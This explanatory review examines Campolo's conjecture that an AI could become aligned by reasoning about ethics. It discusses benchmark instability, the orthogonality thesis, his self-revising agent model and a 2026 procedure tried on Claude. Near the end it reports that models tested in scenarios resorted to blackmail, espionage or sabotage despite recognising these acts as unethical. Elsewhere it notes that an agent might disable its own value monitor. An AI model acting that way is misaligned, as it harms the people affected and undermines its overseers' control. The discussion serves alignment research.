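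Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. That is little more than random variation, since verdicts also changed in 4% to 13% of cases when the models were given the same post repeatedly. Retelling the story from another point of view or in more neutral language altered 24.3%. The prompt format had the largest effect. The researchers compared three formats, which differed in details such as where the instructions appeared and whether the model had to choose from fixed verdicts. A model gave the same verdict in all three in only 35.7% of cases.

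The unstable verdicts were concentrated in ambiguous cases, so these results do not show that a model would change its answer about whether suffering is bad. Newer models may also be steadier than these four. But cases like Campolo's witch hunts are rarely clear to the people involved, and the models became more likely to blame the narrator when van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". An AI that is supposed to condemn a popular practice would have to resist this kind of pressure.

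Researchers disagree about how well the models reason. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that their moral reasoning is "way better" than that of an average human. But *MoReBench* (2025), which scored models' written reasoning about moral dilemmas against lists of criteria, found weaknesses. Most models met between 72.0% and 85.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful recommendations, but on average only 48.0% of those for a clear reasoning process. Recent gains in mathematics and programming had not fully carried over to moral questions. This matters for Campolo's method because he designed his prompts to make the models apply general reasoning skills, learned from problems in fields such as science, to ethics.

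The low scores may be partly due to the marking. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* objects that criteria written by philosophers fail to recognise some reasonable answers, and reaches a much more optimistic view of the models. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, tested open models with a different benchmark and found large differences between them. The models' most persistent weakness was in abductive reasoning, which means finding the most plausible explanation rather than deducing what must follow. In the framework behind that benchmark, the model starts from abstract values such as fairness and loyalty and works out what they require in a particular situation, whereas Campolo's AI would have to discover for itself whether fairness, loyalty or anything else is worth caring about.

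## Whether an AI that knows what is good would act on it

Campolo conjectured that an AI could become aligned and act ethically just by reasoning, but his proposed test measures only what the AI concludes. An AI could pass by judging that reducing suffering is better than maximising it, and then do nothing about suffering or cause more of it. Humans often fail in this way, for instance when they keep up a habit they sincerely believe is wrong.

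In a comment on Campolo's essay, Jon Garcia argued that even an AI that completely understood human emotions and moral systems "would not necessarily be aligned". Before anyone could trust it in general, he wrote, it would also need a suitable "motivational schema", the drives that determine what it pursues. Garcia required these drives to be either aligned from the start or "convergently alignable", which presumably means that they can start out imperfect as long as learning and reflection reliably improve them.

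Campolo replied by quoting his caveat that people would still have to check the AI's moral statements, but this does not answer the objection. The caveat is about whether to believe what the AI says, whereas Garcia doubted that the AI would act on its moral beliefs even if they were correct and sincerely held. The reply makes sense if the goal is a moral adviser whose advice people check, but the conjecture was about an AI that acts ethically. Much of Campolo's later work can be read as a search for what Garcia called convergently alignable drives.

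### Intelligence without moral motivation

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had already called the central claim of the April 2021 essay "dangerously wrong". The reader argued that an AI with perfect knowledge of morality might disregard it and act in its own interest, as many humans do. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and the reader asked why it would not apply. The reader added that moral realists who reject the thesis still have to explain psychopaths.

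Campolo repeated that he claimed only that one such agent is possible, and referred to the 2012 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He noted that the thesis could be true even if there were moral facts that motivated everyone who fully understood them, since a machine could plan very well without fully understanding them. Campolo said that he had not spent much time on the research on psychopaths and that the evidence did not seem easy to interpret.

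The orthogonality thesis and the conjecture may both be true. The thesis is that very intelligent agents with bad goals are possible, and the conjecture is that an AI *can* become aligned by reasoning. If both are true, intelligence and knowledge are not enough to make an AI act on its moral conclusions, and Campolo has to say what else about its design would.

A commenter on *Free agents* gave a more specific version of the psychopath objection. The commenter recalled stories in which people tried to teach sociopaths to care about others, but the sociopaths used what they learned about ordinary people's values to manipulate them. These stories are weak evidence, since the commenter was unsure where they came from. But if an AI behaved like this, teaching it more about morality would make it more dangerous.

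Campolo had conceded part of this in the post. He thought that making a person with very bad intentions much more intelligent would probably not change their mind. He suggested that in some classes of agents, intelligence might come with another property that makes ethical behaviour more likely. He called this property "wisdom", with an asterisk to mark the word as a placeholder, and did not define it.

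Some people accept that an AI could be intelligent without being moral but doubt that this will happen in practice. In *Dialogue*, an online conversation about whether there is a natural abstraction of good, one participant describes changing position twice. Until 2012, this person believed that an AI superhuman in every cognitive domain would also be superhuman at morality. Later, systems like AlphaZero, which mastered board games without learning anything about ethics, seemed strong evidence that strategic and moral ability can be separated. The participant still thinks they can be, but now believes that the most efficient way to build a strategically capable AI is to have it learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent, and that this makes alignment much easier. This view is more favorable to Campolo's proposal than Garcia's is, but it relies on the AI learning human concepts,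 whereas Campolo hoped that the AI would need only facts and reasoning.

### An agent that revises its own values

*Free agents*, which Campolo posted on 27 December 2023, describes an agent that can change what it wants. The agent builds a map of the world in which each point is a state of affairs and each arrow is an action leading from one state to another. An evaluation, *f*, assigns a number to every state, and the agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. The designer chooses the initial *f*.

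The agent can also perform "mental actions" in a private workspace, such as loading information, changing it or comparing it with something in memory. It learns by practice what these actions do, and a sequence of them amounts to reasoning. From time to time it reasons about *f* itself and revises it. Campolo describes the revision in words, but it can be written as

*f*(new) = U(*f*(old), K, R)

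where K is the agent's knowledge of the world, R is the way it reasons, and U is the rule that produces the new evaluation. The toy model does not specify U. If U takes no account of the agent's moral beliefs, the agent could learn everything there is to know about ethics and still want exactly what it wanted before.

Campolo anticipated this objection in an appendix. He suggested adding to the model the assumption that the agent will form "beliefs about value", which by definition make the agent update its evaluation to match them. He admitted that this takes for granted the moral motivation the critic says is missing. He defended the assumption by saying that certain facts, such as the existence of extreme suffering, seem to motivate some complex agents on their own.

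Campolo also sketched a mechanism that could lead an AI to act on its beliefs. A robot follows programmed rules, but its memory also contains the belief that yellow is the most important colour. At first this belief has no effect. Then a monitor inside the robot detects that its actions conflict with the belief, saves an action that fits the belief better, forces the robot to take that action the next time the situation arises, and overwrites the old rule. Eventually the robot chooses yellow shoes over red ones for New Year's Eve. In a free agent, beliefs reached by reasoning would replace the one about yellow.

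The robot example shows that nothing mysterious is needed for an agent to start acting on its values. But the designer has to install the monitor, which would make the agent act on a belief in cruelty as reliably as on a belief in kindness. Campolo also says the agent will have no incentive to remove the monitor unless keeping it strongly conflicts with the initial evaluation. An agent that started out wanting something else badly enough would therefore have a reason to disable it.

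This supports a commenter who considered the initial evaluation "extremely central" and thought Campolo was paying it too little attention. Campolo replied that the more convergence he saw in experiments, the less the starting point would interest him. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he gave the example of people who worry about the suffering of wild snakes and insects despite an instinctive aversion to these animals. He thought that someone who lost their empathy would find it harder to care about such animals, or about anyone, but would not stop completely. That may be right, but this person would have formed their values while they still had empathy, which the AI in the conjecture would never have had.

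Another commenter was puzzled that the model could not represent uncertainty. If the number attached to a state is the agent's best estimate of its value, the agent records 0 both for a state it knows to be worthless and for one it considers equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, even though in the second case it ought to be careful and find out more. The commenter wanted the agent to keep many possible world models and value systems, each with a probability, and to update the probabilities on evidence. Leaving out uncertainty is awkward because Campolo counted moral uncertainty among the advantages of free agents. He answered that the toy model was only indicative and that real agents would be more complex. In 2025 he added a note to the post saying he was "a bit unsatisfied" with the model, which describes what such an agent looks like from the outside but leaves many details underspecified.

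### The argument from conscious experience

On 22 August 2025 Campolo published "With enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally", in which he argued for the much stronger claim in the title. A conscious agent here has experiences, can act, and can feel good or bad. Acting morally means taking others' experiences into account with relative impartiality, and doing so because one's own reasoning has identified this as important. A child who behaves well only to avoid upsetting strict parents is not acting morally in this sense.

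The argument traces how such an agent might develop:

1. The agent learns from reward. Accurate beliefs usually help it to get what it wants, so it learns to reason reliably and to act on what it finds out.
2. It knows from its own life what suffering and pleasure feel like, and it works out that other minds feel them too.
3. To a rational agent that knows all this, good and bad experiences seem to matter more than other things, *no matter who has them*.
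4. The agent therefore lets other people's experiences guide its actions, because it judges them to be important.

The argument depends most on its third step, which Campolo supports with a thought experiment. You learn that you will suffer greatly unless you press a button, and you have time to decide calmly. In a second version, the person who will suffer is a stranger, and you will feel no guilt, empathy or sadistic pleasure whatever you do. Campolo expects many readers to press the button both times. Since nobody is in pain during either decision, he takes this to suggest that similar reasoning lies behind both.

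But self-interest alone would explain pressing the button to save oneself, and it gives no reason to save the stranger. Readers who press it for the stranger also bring moral views formed over a lifetime of empathy and upbringing, and imagining that they feel nothing does not remove those views. Campolo acknowledged that the experiment "doesn't prove anything". To answer an agent that thinks nothing matters, he fell back on a version of his wager against nihilism.

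The claim is also hard to refute, because it says only that *some* amount of knowledge would be enough. When a conscious agent behaves badly, Campolo can say that it doesn't know enough yet. He said roughly this about antisocial people, and asked whether the most immoral person imaginable would stay the same after a week of living through the worst experiences any human has ever had. He did say that it would count against his view if people built many different AIs and none ever acted morally without moral directives.

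One commenter tested the argument on an imaginary stamp-collecting machine that has a perfect model of reality, calculates how many stamps each possible sequence of outputs would bring in, and chooses the sequence that brings in the most. It knows every moral fact, including that stamps are not particularly important, and it knows how to modify itself. The commenter thought Campolo had assumed his conclusion by expecting the agent to ask what is moral when choosing its biases. This machine would choose whichever biases brought in the most stamps.

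Campolo answered that the commenter had left out consciousness, the basic premise of his argument. He agreed that an unconscious stamp collector seemed possible, and said that knowledge does not appear to affect such a machine's behaviour the way it affects a conscious agent's. He maintained that a conscious stamp collector would eventually ask why it was collecting stamps and end up acting morally. He said that if he was wrong, his most likely error was in how he divided the world into conscious agents and everything else.

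This reply gives up much of the 2021 position, when Campolo conjectured that an AI could act ethically without qualia. In 2025 his main argument required an agent that feels, and he rejected the claim that *any* AI would act morally if it knew enough. He tried to leave open the possibility that unconscious AIs could become moral too, suggesting that conscious agents do so because of certain properties that other systems might share. But he could not say what those properties were, and without knowing them an engineer cannot tell whether a given AI resembles the conscious agent or the stamp collector.

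### How a judgement could gain control

In a further theoretical post, written mostly at the alignment seminar AFFINE in 2026, Campolo models a "wanton", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 term for a creature that has desires but does not care which of them moves it. Campolo treats the wanton as a bundle of forces, such as reflexes, habits and emotions, each of which pushes with some strength towards each available action. The wanton takes the action with the strongest total push. One of the forces is its sense of what is worth doing, which reasoning can change. When the wanton becomes able to reason about itself, it notices this force and asks whether to be guided by it. Campolo expects it to conclude that acting on a reliable judgement of what is worth doing is better than acting on impulse. It then prefers to be moved by that judgement, so it is no longer a wanton.

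Suppose an agent can keep some money or give it away. Its habits favour keeping the money with strength 3, and its judgement favours giving it away with strength 2, so it keeps the money although it thinks it shouldn't. If reflection leads the agent to double the influence of its judgement, that strength rises to 4 and it gives the money away. But if its judgement starts with strength 0, doubling changes nothing. Campolo's mechanism can strengthen a link between judgement and action, but the link has to exist already, as Garcia had said in 2021. Campolo also assumes in the post, without arguing for it again, that agents of this kind would agree that reducing suffering is among the things most worth doing.

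### The 2026 procedure for language models

In a practical companion post, also from 2026, Campolo proposed a way to turn a language model into something closer to an independent moral agent. He had in mind a chatbot that gives moral advice, not a system that acts on its own in the world. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with a base model. Developers can use an ordinary one or train a new one on text that contains no ethical philosophy or politics.
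2. Post-train it to solve problems by reasoning, from common sense to difficult science, instead of training it to be a nice assistant. Leave out ethical dilemmas.
3. Ask it for the strongest arguments that some things matter and that value is a human invention. It then compares them, decides how to act, and proposes a change to itself that reflects both its conclusion and the reasoning behind it.
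4. Have people read the proposal and carry it out if it seems "thoughtful and sensible". The change could be a new standing instruction or an entirely new training procedure.
5. Repeat until further changes make little difference to the model's behaviour.

The procedure is much more concrete than anything in the 2021 essay, and it deals with motivation directly by having people alter the model to act on the conclusion it has reached. However, the fourth step reintroduces human values. In Campolo's own example of the year 1500, reviewers who approved of witch hunts might well have found a proposal to condemn them neither thoughtful nor sensible. The fifth step does not guarantee a good result either, because a model can also settle into bad behaviour and stop changing.

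Campolo tried the third step on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a finished model that Anthropic had already trained to behave well. Claude argued both sides and decided in favour of what it called "perspectival moral realism", the view that a universe without minds has no value in it, but that once conscious beings exist, there are real facts about what is good or bad for them. Claude relied mainly on how suffering feels from the inside, and added a wager for anyone still uncertain. Campolo reported a very similar but less elaborate result from an uncensored version of Claude Opus 4.7.

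Claude also pointed out a gap in its own argument. Showing that suffering is bad for the sufferer does not show that anyone else has a reason to prevent it. Claude considered the step from the first claim to the second defensible but said it had not fully argued for it. Campolo's argument of August 2025 depends on the same step, which matters more for an AI than for a human because an AI may have no suffering of its own to start from.

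The change Claude proposed was a long text for users to paste in before their requests, with instructions for a model to reason from first principles, be honest, avoid flattery and moralising, and remain open to being wrong. Campolo was most impressed that Claude proposed passing on a way of reasoning and not only a verdict. In the trial he published in April, Gemini had instead adopted a fixed principle.

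When Campolo asked whether this text was the best option, Claude doubted it. A prompt "cannot rewrite weights", the numbers that training produces, so it can influence a model's answers only slightly. Claude also thought that a model told to reason from first principles might only imitate such reasoning. It expected changes to the principles Anthropic uses in training to have more effect, though it saw a tension between recommending humility about ethics and building its own conclusions into a model.

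The trial covered only the reasoning step. Campolo did not train a model without ethics, post-train one on neutral problems, or retrain one in the way the model had suggested, so nobody knows whether the full procedure would change how a model behaves. In *Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026), a model reviews the ethics of its own reasoning and outputs in a "conscience step", and training then steers it away from unethical outputs. But Kolář takes human ethics as the standard, whereas Campolo wants the model to work out its own.

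### What models do when their values are at stake

Evidence from 2025 confirms that a model can recognise that an act is wrong and do it anyway. In June of that year, Anthropic published a report on agentic misalignment, in which it tested models from several developers as agents in controlled scenarios. Some of them resorted to blackmail, espionage or sabotage, and some acknowledged in their reasoning that what they were about to do was unethical. The scenarios were artificial, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

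Reviewers following Campolo's procedure would therefore have to test what a model does after each change, rather than rely on what it concludes about right and wrong.
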